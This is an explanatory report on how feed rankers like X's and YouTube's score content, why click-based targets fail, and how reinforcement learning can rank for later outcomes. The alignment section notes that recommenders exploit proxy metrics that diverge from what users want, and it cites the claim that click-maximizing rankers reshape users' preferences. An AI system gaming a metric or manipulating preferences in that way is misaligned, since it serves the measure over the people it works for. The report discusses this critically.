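# Ranking for later outcomes instead of clicks, and the risks of proxy metrics

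## How does a feed choose what to show?

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a collection too large to browse, such as the posts on a social network or the videos on YouTube. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed soon after. Social networks adopted them only in the 2010s, according to an essay on social media algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. The most important part for this report is the ranker, the model that scores candidate items and sets their order on a feed or page.

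Most rankers score an item by predicting what the user will do with it in the next few seconds, such as click, like or keep watching. A ranker can instead target a downstream outcome, which happens after the immediate response and partly because of it. Examples include a return visit next week and the user's own judgement, a month later, that the time was well spent. Changing the target raises technical problems, since the outcome arrives late and hundreds of items share the credit for it. It also raises the question of whose interests the new target serves.

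### One visit, from request to training data

When someone opens the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter), the system first loads their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two places, according to the documentation of its code (X, 2026). One is a store of recent posts from accounts the person follows. The other is a search across everyone else's posts. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This gathering step cuts millions of posts to a few thousand. It can be crude because it doesn't have to put the posts in order.

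Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. The rest go to the ranker, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots). For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply, repost it, open it, follow its author, press "not interested", report it, and so on. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen such predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code X released that August, counts about sixty. X prevents the ranker from using one candidate post when making predictions for another, so a post's predictions depend on the user and the post but not on the rest of the batch.

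A formula combines the predictions into one score. The system sorts posts by that score, makes some adjustments, keeps 50 posts and shows 35. The other 15 are spares to replace any posts that a final visibility check removes.

As the user scrolls, the system logs likes, pauses and skipped posts, and this log trains later versions of the model. The log grows quickly. The Knight essay gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos that average 20 seconds and skipping half of them. That person would leave records on more than half a million videos. But the log holds responses only to items that some earlier version of the system selected.

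### The weighted sum

The combining formula is the same in outline at X and at Facebook:

score = Σ (weight of response × predicted probability of response)

The model learns the probabilities from data, and the company chooses the weights, which set how much each response counts. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them on the Russian site SecurityLab.

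Suppose a user follows a news account that has just posted a provocative headline (post A), and the wider search has found a stranger's repair guide (post B). This table uses X's weights from August. The probabilities are invented and higher than most real ones.

| Response | Weight | Probability, A | Contribution, A | Probability, B | Contribution, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the post (click) | 0.4 | 20% | 0.080 | 8% | 0.032 |
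| Like | 0.5 | 3% | 0.015 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 0.4% | 0.020 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.010 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.05% | −0.022 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.001% | −0.002 |
| Score | | | 0.107 | | 0.138 |

The repair guide ranks first, even though the headline is two and a half times as likely to get a click. A ranker that sorted by predicted clicks alone would put the headline first. This ranker would do the same if X cut the weight on copied links from 20 to 5. The predictions would stay the same, but the headline would score 0.100 and the guide 0.078.

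The weight on reports multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. Soon after the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so on 14 August X's developers added an explanation to the code. As Antipov relays it, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight the chance of a report would hardly affect the score.

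X then adjusts the summed scores. It multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, which lowers the repair guide to 0.104 and puts the headline narrowly back on top. It also reduces the scores of successive posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and none keeps less than 25%. A further step accepts some lower-scoring posts for variety, so that near-identical posts do not appear close together.

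Facebook's formula, introduced in 2018 under the name "meaningful social interactions", had a multiplier of its own for how close the user was to the person posting. In principle the model should have learned from the data that people like hearing from friends. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reads the multiplier as a deliberate push against the rest of the formula: Facebook accepted less engagement now in the hope of more satisfaction later, which the system could not measure. (Engagement here means any recorded behaviour that a platform counts, such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent.)

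### What a click records

The click-through rate, or CTR, is the share of showings of an item that lead to a click. If a site shows a headline 2,000 times and gets 60 clicks, the CTR is 3%. The first web banner advertisement, for AT&T in 1994, had a CTR of 44%, while banners now average about 0.1%. A ranker uses a predicted CTR for each pair of user and item, so the same headline may have a predicted CTR of 9% for one reader and 0.5% for another.

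A click records that an item appeared and that the user chose to open it, but not what happened next. Someone who leaves after three seconds counts the same as someone who reads to the end. The absence of a click is just as ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the headline, learned all they needed from it, or never looked that far down the page. People also pay more attention to items near the top, so a platform has to separate an item's appeal from the advantage of its position before it can learn much from clicks or their absence. Clicks also don't record the user's motive, and neither do richer signals. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study in which X's ranking treated outrage as though it were interest.

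The click became a standard target mostly because it is convenient to learn from. Clicks are plentiful, and even the showings that produce none are usable examples. Clicks arrive within seconds, so engineers can retrain a model on yesterday's behaviour and soon see whether it predicts better. Each click also belongs to one item, whereas a user's return next Tuesday could be caused by any of several hundred posts from this week, a friend's message, or a rainy afternoon. The Knight essay makes this point about engagement in general: companies care about revenue and about people returning, but they have no good way to connect a decision about one post to either.

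Clicks are no longer the main target on the largest platforms. YouTube switched from ranking by click-through rate to ranking by expected watch time in 2012, and a click has less weight than a like in the table above. But watch time and likes share the properties that made clicks attractive, and they too measure only the immediate response.

### Three ways to frame the task

The system described so far treats ranking as supervised prediction. Engineers take logged records of users, items and responses, fit a model that predicts the response, and sort new items by the prediction. If the model is well calibrated, about three in every hundred showings with a predicted 3% chance of a click will get one. This approach doesn't account for the effects of choosing what to show. For example, a new post that drew no clicks in its first four showings may get a low prediction and never appear again,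 so there is no further data to test the prediction.

A contextual bandit is a way to model how a system chooses what to show. The name comes from the problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. In each round the system receives a context (this user, this device, this time of day), picks an item and gets a reward, the number it is designed to maximize. It learns nothing about the items it didn't pick. Because the aim is a high total reward over many rounds, it sometimes helps to show an item of uncertain appeal to learn how well it does. X's code does this in a modest way, by lifting one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The code also contains a bandit method for choosing which post to try, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that method switched off by default.

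A bandit still assumes that today's choice has no bearing on who turns up tomorrow. The Markov decision process drops that assumption. It has four main parts, and a feed supplies an example of each:

- The state is what the system knows about the user at this moment: recent activity, followed accounts, time since the last visit.
- The action is what the system shows, either a single item or a whole ordered list. Filling ten places from 50 candidates allows about 37 quadrillion different lists, which is one reason rankers usually score items one at a time.
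- The reward is a number that arrives after the action. It could be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, or 1 if the user comes back within a week.
- The policy is the rule that picks an action given the state. "Sort by the weighted sum and show the top 35" is a policy.

After each action, the user moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends on the old state and on what the system showed. Rewards add up across visits, and later ones usually count for less.

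Suppose the reward is clicks. Of the two posts in the table, the headline brings 0.20 expected clicks now and the repair guide 0.08, so a bandit that already knows both figures picks the headline. Suppose also that a visit tomorrow would bring three more clicks, and that the user returns with a probability of 50% after the headline and 60% after the guide. Looking one visit ahead, the headline is worth 0.20 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.70 clicks and the guide 0.08 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.88. The guide is worth more whenever its chance of a return is more than four percentage points higher than the headline's. A single post will rarely make that much difference, so a forward-looking ranker has to detect effects that are usually smaller than this.

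A ranker is called myopic if it scores each item only by the predicted immediate response. Standard supervised rankers are myopic, and so are contextual bandits with an immediate reward. Most attempts to rank for later outcomes draw on reinforcement learning, the family of methods for learning a good policy in a Markov decision process. In all of these attempts, the state records the user's behaviour rather than what is in their mind, so two people with identical logs may be enjoying themselves to very different degrees.

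### Tests, proxies and Goodhart's law

Platforms compare rankers with A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to one of two versions of a system and compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version each group received. The test measures only what happens while it runs, often a few weeks.

Retention, a common measure in such tests, is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a week or a month. If 400,000 of a group's million users return within seven days, the group's seven-day retention is 40%. Small changes matter to a large platform because half a percentage point is 5,000 people in every million.

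A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome somebody wants. Engagement is a proxy for the revenue and loyalty a company wants. Retention is also a proxy if the goal is user welfare, meaning how well off users are rather than how much they do on the platform.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. While YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, clickbait thumbnails spread, and a click became evidence about the thumbnail more than about the video.

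### What platforms had published by the end of 2026

X has opened more of its recommendation algorithm than any other major social network. When it released an earlier batch of code at the start of the year, it was the only one to have opened any part, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that this code was "redacted" and that nobody could really use it for an audit. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, pointed out that the training data and the final model were missing.

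The August release addressed part of the complaint. It added the weights, the filters and the code that trains the model, and made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still have synthetic data instead of the real log, and they cannot check that X runs the published code.

Other companies describe their targets in words. TikTok's documentation lists watching a video to the end as a strong signal but gives no formula. Outsiders know the details of Facebook's 2018 formula largely because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents.

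Even X's numbers go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick tracked the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Over the same months, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 and the weight on a click fell from 0.4 to 0.274. Changing only these three weights in the table returns the repair guide to first place, with a score of 0.101 after its 0.75 discount, compared with 0.076 for the headline.

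The kinds of behaviour that count have also changed. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently did not use dwell time, the seconds a user spends looking at a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed that, because people stare at plenty of things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code does count dwell time, giving each predicted second a weight of 0.004. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and says a labelled post gets no credit for the replies it is likely to receive, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule is active.

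All fifteen predictions in X's May documentation are about how the viewer will respond to the post on the screen or to its author, not whether the viewer will come back.

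## Why might predicted clicks be the wrong target?

Critics of click-based ranking make two complaints, which they often conflate. The first is that clicks don't measure the right thing. People decide whether to click from a title and a thumbnail, before they have seen the item, so ranking by predicted clicks favours items that promise more than they deliver. The second is that clicks cover too short a period, leaving out the item's effect on the user's later visits.

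Clicks may be the wrong quantity to measure, and they may be measured over too short a horizon. These problems call for different remedies. A better immediate signal, such as how long someone reads after clicking, can fix the first problem but not the second, because an item can be accurately presented and satisfying and still have no later benefit.

### An item that starts a habit

Suppose a feed has one free slot and two candidates for it. Users click item A 20% of the time, and it leads nowhere. They click item B 10% of the time, and one click in five starts a habit of 30 later visits, each worth one click. Showing A is worth 0.20 clicks. Showing B is worth 0.10 clicks at once, plus a 2% chance (0.10 × 0.20) of 30 more:

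0.10 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.70

Sorting by CTR picks A, which is worth less than a third as much as B.

Nothing in this example requires A to be clickbait. Say that A is a good four-minute match report, B is the first four-minute lesson of a guitar course, and everyone who clicks on either watches to the end. A switch from clicks to minutes watched then leaves the order as it was, and so does counting one visit ahead:

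| What the ranker counts | Item A | Item B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks now | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| Minutes watched now | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| Clicks now and on the next visit | 0.20 | 0.12 | A |
| Clicks now and on all 30 later visits | 0.20 | 0.70 | B |

Suppose instead that A has a misleading thumbnail, and people who click on it close it after ten seconds. A then gets an average of two seconds of viewing each time it is shown, compared with 24 for B. Ranking by watch time now puts B first, although the ranker still has no information about the guitar habit.

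The figures are optimistic for B, but B would win with much weaker ones. It stays ahead as long as more than one click in 30 starts a habit or, if one click in five does, as long as the habit lasts more than five visits. The comparison also assumes that the 30 visits are extra and that a click next month is worth as much as a click today. If the user would have made 25 of the visits anyway, B only ties with A. Engineers usually reduce the weight of later rewards with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. With a factor of 0.9, B is worth 0.27 and still wins, but with 0.8 it is worth 0.18 and loses.

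### From clicks to time spent

The discussion forum LessWrong tested an outside company's recommendation engine on its front page. A randomly assigned test group clicked 20–30% more than the control group, a success by the usual standard of an A/B test. But the developer found that the engine had increased clicks by showing people the most clickbait-like posts on the site, such as one whose title began "If you weren't such an idiot". The developer wrote in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* that the algorithm was "good at the stated objective but not my actual objective".

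The engine also had data on whether people scrolled to the comments and whether they voted. Votes were rare, and the clickbait-like posts got at least as many as newer posts did. Two crude rules helped. One rotated the recommendations, and the other fixed the mix by age, so that half the posts were over a year old and only a fifth were under 30 days old. The CTR fell, but the developer kept the rules. This is one person's judgement about one small site, but that person could read the recommended posts and compare them with the metric, which is hard to do for a billion users.

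*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014) describes a popular older rule for search engines, counting a click only if the searcher stays on the page for about 30 seconds or more. This excludes clicks from people who leave at once, but no single threshold suits every page. One searcher spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms and left dissatisfied. Another wanted something to serve with chicken parmesan and was satisfied in 19 seconds. Kim and colleagues therefore modelled how long satisfied and dissatisfied people stay for different kinds of query and page.

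Companies applied the same idea to feeds and news pages. In 2014, Yahoo researchers described using dwell time, adjusted for device and context, to judge how relevant an article was to a particular reader. Facebook used the time people spent on outside links to detect clickbait.

The best-known change is YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), which YouTube posted that March, compared choosing videos by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. From the following week, time watched would be the main signal for choosing related and recommended videos, although clicks would still count. In August, YouTube explained that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, whether or not people kept watching, and gave thumbnails showing cleavage as an example. It extended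 the change to search in October.

Cristos Goodrow of YouTube told WNYC Studios that a shop assistant can tell you which camera most people buy, but it would be more useful to know how much customers liked the camera once they had it. Watch time was supposed to supply that second kind of information about videos. The analogy slightly overstates what watch time measures, since nobody had asked viewers whether they liked the video, only recorded that they kept watching.

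YouTube later said that views fell 20% immediately. The August post also reported an immediate rise in the time people spent watching across the site, without giving a figure. Press coverage from the period seems to conflict with that. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that both views and total time had been falling since January, while the average viewing time per video rose from 3.39 minutes to 3.95. That is a rise of 17%, but when views fall by 20%, each one has to last 25% longer to keep total time level. The two accounts may both be right, because YouTube may have compared groups of users in an experiment, whereas a trend over several months includes everything else that changed on the site. But the public record doesn't establish how much more people watched because of the new target, or whether they were glad they did. YouTube took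 longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier, and noted that it also brought in more revenue.

The new target also covered a somewhat longer period. YouTube said it was counting the next view and "successive views thereafter", so a video earned credit for lengthening the whole session. It warned creators that shortening a video so that people finished a larger share of it would not help. Under this target, a two-minute clip that leads to three more videos can rank above a ten-minute one after which everybody leaves. But the session ends when the viewer closes the site, so the target doesn't count the guitar student's return next week.

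Watch time had its own problems. YouTube later acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal", in a post that describes, from personal experience, staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube began asking some viewers to rate what they had watched, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts ratings for viewers who don't respond. Ratings are a better measure of whether someone liked a video, but they still reflect only the viewer's opinion of the video they have just seen.

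### Articles that get clicks and articles that lead to more

*Optimization in Online Content Recommendation Services* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2016) measures how much the items people click differ from the items that keep them reading. It uses data from Outbrain, a company that supplies the boxes of links at the bottom of news articles. Each click takes the reader to another article with its own box, so one recommendation affects the chance that the reader clicks on the next. At the sites examined, between 15% and 30% of clicks came after the first click of a visit.

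They gave every article two scores. Clickability is an article's power to attract a click when it appears as a link, and depends mostly on the title, since that is usually all the reader sees. Engageability is its power to lead readers on to something else once they have opened it. In their model, a link from article x to article y has the weight

exp(engageability of x + clickability of y + adjustments)

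and the chance of a click on the link is this weight divided by one plus the sum of the weights of all the links in the box. The adjustments cover the link's position, whether the two articles share a topic and whether the reader has used such boxes before. News goes stale quickly, so the researchers estimated the scores afresh for every two hours of a 30-day period, each time from about two million recommendations and 100,000 clicks.

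Across 5,012 articles, the correlation between clickability and engageability was 0.03, so a title's appeal was almost useless for predicting whether the article would lead to more reading. Besbes and colleagues call articles with high clickability and low engageability "traffic traps". A click-based ranker keeps showing them because people keep clicking on them. It rarely shows articles with the opposite profile, even though their readers tend to go on to read more.

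The article on the screen predicted the next click better than the links beneath it did. A model given only the current article and the reader's experience scored 0.70 at predicting clicks in the following two hours, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model given information about the links but not the current article scored 0.63.

Besbes and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented headlines. Every reader clicks on "Starlet arrested again!!!" and then leaves. Three quarters click on a report about a mission to Saturn, and all of those then click on the starlet. Myopic ranking, which considers only the next click, starts with the starlet and gets one click per reader, while starting with Saturn gets an average of 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. They also proved that, in a worst case constructed for the proof, with enough articles and a long enough visit, myopic ranking can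 get almost none of the clicks that the best possible sequence would. In simulations based on their estimates from real articles, perfect planning produced roughly 50% more clicks per visit than myopic ranking, and looking one step ahead captured 70–90% of that gain.

Outbrain then let them try a rough version on live traffic. The original algorithm scored articles by CTR. The new one used

CTR × (1 + exit-CTR)

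where exit-CTR is the share of an article's views after which the reader went on to at least one more page. The test ran for 56 hours in December 2013 on one media site, and changed about a third of the unsponsored links that the test group saw. Clicks per visit on those links rose by 9.86%.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the correlation. Some articles may have high engageability only because they attract people who browse a lot anyway, but if that fully explained the correlation, recommending them to everyone would have produced no gain. But the estimate is imprecise. Only three of the 14 four-hour batches showed a significant gain by themselves, and one of those passed only a lenient test. The overall regression estimates a gain of 7.9% of the baseline, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from about 1%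 to 15%. The experiment also included only readers who had just clicked on a recommended link, which most visitors don't do.

Under the Outbrain formula, item B could at best tie with item A, because exit-CTR can't exceed 1 and so can at most double an article's score. If one click in five leads to another, B scores 0.12, as in the table. The experiment supports a horizon of two clicks instead of one, but conclusions about habits need evidence across visits. Spotify has reported a comparable gap between the shows people try and the shows they keep listening to. YouTube says that demoting salacious and tabloid videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with not demoting them. Such videos may put people off coming back, but longer sessions could also explain the increase.

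### The alignment version

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Most of the research concerns artificial general intelligence, a future AI that could do most of what humans can. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders already have a small version of the problem. They wrote that the metrics behind Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and Twitter were easy to measure and improve but "only weakly correlated with what users care about". Thousands of engineers were using a large share of the world's computing power to raise those metrics. When a metric differs slightly from users' interests, a weak optimizer does little harm, but a powerful one finds the cases where the two diverge. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* also treats alignment as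 a problem for today's narrow systems.

Vendrov and Nixon were concerned with time spent and the number of daily active users as well as clicks, so YouTube's 2012 change would not have satisfied them. A ranker trained on return visits would not have satisfied them either, if it only got more people to open the app each day. They wanted recommendations to follow what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has further claimed that click-maximizing rankers change people's preferences to make them more predictable.

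The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate which problems most deserve money and careers, so it tried to estimate the size of this one. It estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on the large platforms, or about 100 million person-years a year. If better-aligned recommenders made that time just 1% better, the gain would be a million years of healthy life a year. The hours are a reasonable estimate, but the 1% is a guess. The post said the total could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller, and Vendrov said he had "very low confidence" that the resulting scores meant anything.

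Most of their case rested instead on benefits to AGI alignment. Recommender alignment and AGI alignment both have to learn from scarce human feedback and withstand people who try to game the system, and a recommender with a billion users would quickly show which ideas work.

In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed their evidence that recommenders cause harm. Vendrov and Nixon had blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization, citing four links. Two went to news articles, which Shah ignores on principle. The third went to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, in which Shah could find no connection to harmed relationships. The last concerned phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why recommenders were to blame when the cause could just as easily be email. He was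 not convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem.

A note added to the post in October 2021 agrees that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative", and says that the main argument did not strongly depend on it. That's right for the benefits to AGI research. But an argument against clicks depends much less on radicalization than on the claim that easy metrics are only weakly correlated with what users care about. The note doesn't address that claim, and the post gives no measurement for it.

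Shah's other objection applies to any proposal for a better target. Without a specific problem to fix, changing a system this large may do harm as easily as good. Suppose a company trains its ranker on people's considered judgements of what they watched. It may collect only a few thousand judgements, so the ranker may go badly wrong on items unlike the ones people judged. The judges may differ from the users, and a ranker that avoids mindless fun will fail the users who came for it. Or people may reject everything frivolous when asked to reflect, then find the resulting recommendations so dull that they stop using the service. Vendrov thought optimizing for considered judgement was likely to be hugely positive even if recommenders were doing no particular harm, but neither Vendrov nor Shah had data on this.

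### How would anyone measure it?

Ted Sanders, who worked on Netflix's recommender at the time, replied to Vendrov and Nixon by asking how to measure a recommender's alignment with its users' interests. Sanders thought Netflix's recommender was already aligned in the basic sense that people would certainly prefer its suggestions to random ones, but did not know what would count as progress beyond that.

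Sanders saw three difficulties with asking users what they want. Users say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. Only a small fraction of them rate anything. And if Netflix served what people say they want and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether they truly preferred to be without Netflix. Sanders added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing, so it should be aligned with its users as long as they spend their money on what they want.

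On balance, this last point supports a longer horizon, because a renewed subscription is a later outcome and Sanders trusts it more than hours viewed. Renewal is still an imperfect measure, since people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer want, and feeds funded by advertising have no renewals to count. Another commenter had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more time on the site than the commenter wanted. That commenter proposed a minimal standard, that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. An experiment could compare people with and without recommendations, but the experimenters would still have to define and measure "better off".

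Shah's and Sanders's objections don't affect the argument from items A and B that click-based ranking can be a mistake by the platform's own standards, because that argument counts only clicks. It requires that items differ in what they lead to, that CTR is a poor guide to the difference, and that the difference is large enough to outweigh the clicks lost today. The Outbrain data support the first two conditions within a single visit, and the live test gives some support to the third. The argument also explains why companies began to abandon click-based ranking without prompting from altruists.

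The claim that users lose out is much less well supported. In the example, each of the 30 later visits is assumed to be worth one click, so the total would be the same if the guitar course were a betting tipster's channel. Showing that the user gains from B requires a measure of user welfare separate from visits, and Sanders's question about how to measure it went largely unanswered.

Even a company that cares only about visits has trouble finding item B. Item A's 20% click rate is clear within an hour. Item B starts a habit about once in every 50 times it is shown, and the thirtieth visit may come months later, after the user has seen thousands of other things.

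## How can a ranker learn from outcomes that arrive later?

To put the guitar lesson (item B) above the match report (item A), a ranker needs a score that counts future visits. It also has to estimate that score from an older ranker's logs, because no large platform will show random pages to all its users to collect data. Reinforcement learning has a standard definition of this score and several ways to estimate it.

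### Adding up later rewards

The discounted return is the sum of every reward from now on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay. If γ is the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is 0, the ranker is myopic. When γ is 1, a click next month counts as much as a click now.

In the guitar example, each visit is one step and brings one click, so a habit of 30 visits is worth γ + γ² + … + γ³⁰. Each showing of B brings 0.10 immediate clicks on average and has a 2% chance of starting the habit.

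| Discount factor | Value of the habit | Item A | Item B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.11 | A |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 0.20 | 0.27 | B |
| 0.99 | 25.8 | 0.20 | 0.62 | B |

The users and items are the same in every row. Only the discount factor determines which item ranks first, and the top item changes at a value of about 0.83. Engineers choose the discount factor, and they can't determine the right value from the logs.

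As a rule of thumb, the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is fewer than two at 0.4, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Its length in time depends on what counts as a step. Ten visits may take a month, while ten short videos take five minutes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) handled irregular visits to YouTube's homepage by discounting according to elapsed time. They multiplied the reward from a later visit by γ^((time between visits)/c), where c sets the time scale. If γ is 0.9, a visit one week later keeps 48% of its value when c is a day and almost none when c is an hour.

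A discount factor close to 1 makes the return noisier, because the return then includes more of everything else that happens to the user. If every visit adds the same amount of independent noise, the variance of the return is about 5 times that of a single visit with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 50 times with 0.99. If an item's effects fade after a few visits, the ranker needs roughly ten times as much data to detect them at 0.99 as at 0.9.

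The chance that a user stays also works like a discount factor, except that the ranker can influence it. Liu and Liu (2020), in *CTR is not Enough*, wrote the expected clicks in a session as

Σ (CTR at position t) × (probability that the user has not left before t)

In a week-long A/B test, an improved click model for an online shopping feed raised the click-through rate (CTR) but reduced clicks per session, because people stopped scrolling sooner. In a long feed, the average number of clicks per session is the CTR divided by the chance of leaving after each item. With a CTR of 10% and a 5% chance of leaving, that is 0.10/0.05 = 2 clicks. If the CTR rises to 11% and the chance of leaving to 6%, the average falls to 1.83.

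### The Bellman equation

Watching one person for 30 visits takes months. The Bellman equation defines the value of one step in terms of the value of the next, so a ranker can learn from shorter sequences of visits.

The value V(s) of a state s is the expected discounted return from that state under a given policy. The Q-function gives the expected return from showing a particular item a now and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy connects them:

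Q(s, a) = expected immediate reward + γ × average of V(s′)

where s′ is the user's next state, and the average covers all the states that could follow.

With γ = 0.9, we can calculate the value of the guitar habit by working backwards from the last visit. The habit is worth 1 click with one visit left, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 with two left, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 with three left. With all 30 left, it is worth 9.58. The Q-value of showing B is therefore 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 9.58 = 0.27, as in the table.

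Each line of that calculation needs only two consecutive visits, and they can come from different people. A learning system can combine one user's first and second lessons with another's twenty-ninth and thirtieth. The usual update rule for doing this, called SARSA, is

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is what the system showed at the next step and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The rule treats the current estimate of Q(s′, a′) as though it were data. Early estimates are poor, and the value of the last lesson reaches the first only after many rounds of updates.

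The method also depends on which features the state includes. If they don't distinguish people who have begun the guitar course from everyone else, the model gives both groups the same average value, and B gets little credit for the habit. Ie and colleagues argue that the features of a mature myopic ranker are usually good enough, because engineers have spent years adding features that help predict behaviour. But they chose those features to predict the next response, so the argument is more plausible for effects over a few visits than for habits that last months.

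### Improving on the current ranker

The simplest way to use Q-values is to estimate them for the current ranker and then show the items with the highest values. This is one step of policy improvement. Suppose the system replaces one of the old ranker's choices with an item that has a higher Q-value, then goes back to following the old ranker. The expected return goes up, by the definition of Q. The same argument applies to each later choice, so a system that always shows the item with the highest Q-value does at least as well as the old ranker. This guarantee assumes exact Q-values, so a company with estimated ones still needs an A/B test. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes Spotify's podcast recommender, which uses this kind of update.

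The weakness is that Q predicts outcomes as if the old ranker will make all the later choices. Suppose the old ranker rarely shows lesson two to people who have finished lesson one. Few people form a habit, so lesson one gets a low Q-value and the improved ranker leaves it at the bottom, even though a ranker that offered the whole course would do well. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) notes that a single improvement step can't guarantee the best policy in general. A company can repeat the cycle by deploying the new ranker, logging what happens and estimating Q again. If the rankers show enough variety, repeating the cycle approaches the best policy.

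Q-learning estimates the best possible ranker's Q-values directly, by replacing Q(s′, a′) in the update with the highest Q-value available at the next step. This is risky when there are only old logs to learn from, because the highest estimate often belongs to an item that the old ranker seldom showed and whose value the model overestimates. No new data arrives to correct the error. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how such errors spread through repeated Bellman updates.

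Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that taking one cautious improvement step beat the published results of methods that repeat the step on a large part of D4RL, a standard benchmark for learning from fixed data. Ie and colleagues found the opposite in a simulation where users browse until they run out of time, and good items use up less of that time. Their best version of Q-learning earned 9.7% more engagement than random recommendations, compared with 8.1% for one-step improvement and 4.5% for a myopic ranker. The results probably differ because their Q-learner kept collecting new data from the simulated users. A platform that learns from last week's logs is closer to the D4RL situation.

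### Training a policy on somebody else's data

Policy-gradient methods skip the Q-function and adjust the policy itself. The policy π gives each item a probability π(a), and its expected return is Σ π(a) × R(a), where R(a) is the return that follows item a. Changing the model's parameters changes the probabilities, so the slope of the expected return is Σ R(a) × ∇π(a), where ∇ means the rate of change as each parameter moves. Since ∇π(a) equals π(a) × ∇log π(a), the slope is

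Σ π(a) × R(a) × ∇log π(a)

This is an average over items that the policy picks, so the system can estimate it by showing items and observing the returns. The resulting algorithm is REINFORCE. If the policy shows an item with probability 0.2 and a return of 3 follows, the update raises the item's score in proportion to 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4 and lowers the scores of the others.

In practice the data comes from an older policy β. Multiplying and dividing by β(a) turns the slope into an average over the old policy's choices:

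Σ β(a) × [π(a)/β(a)] × R(a) × ∇log π(a)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. Suppose that in 1,000 showings the old ranker showed A 900 times and B 100 times. With the returns for γ = 0.9, the log contains a total return of 180 from A and 27 from B. Training without weights leads to a policy that shows each item in proportion to these totals, so A would keep 87% of the showings, mainly because it had 90% before. Suppose instead that we use weights and the new policy currently shows each item half the time. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B, so the weighted totals are 100 and 135, and the update moves the policy towards B.

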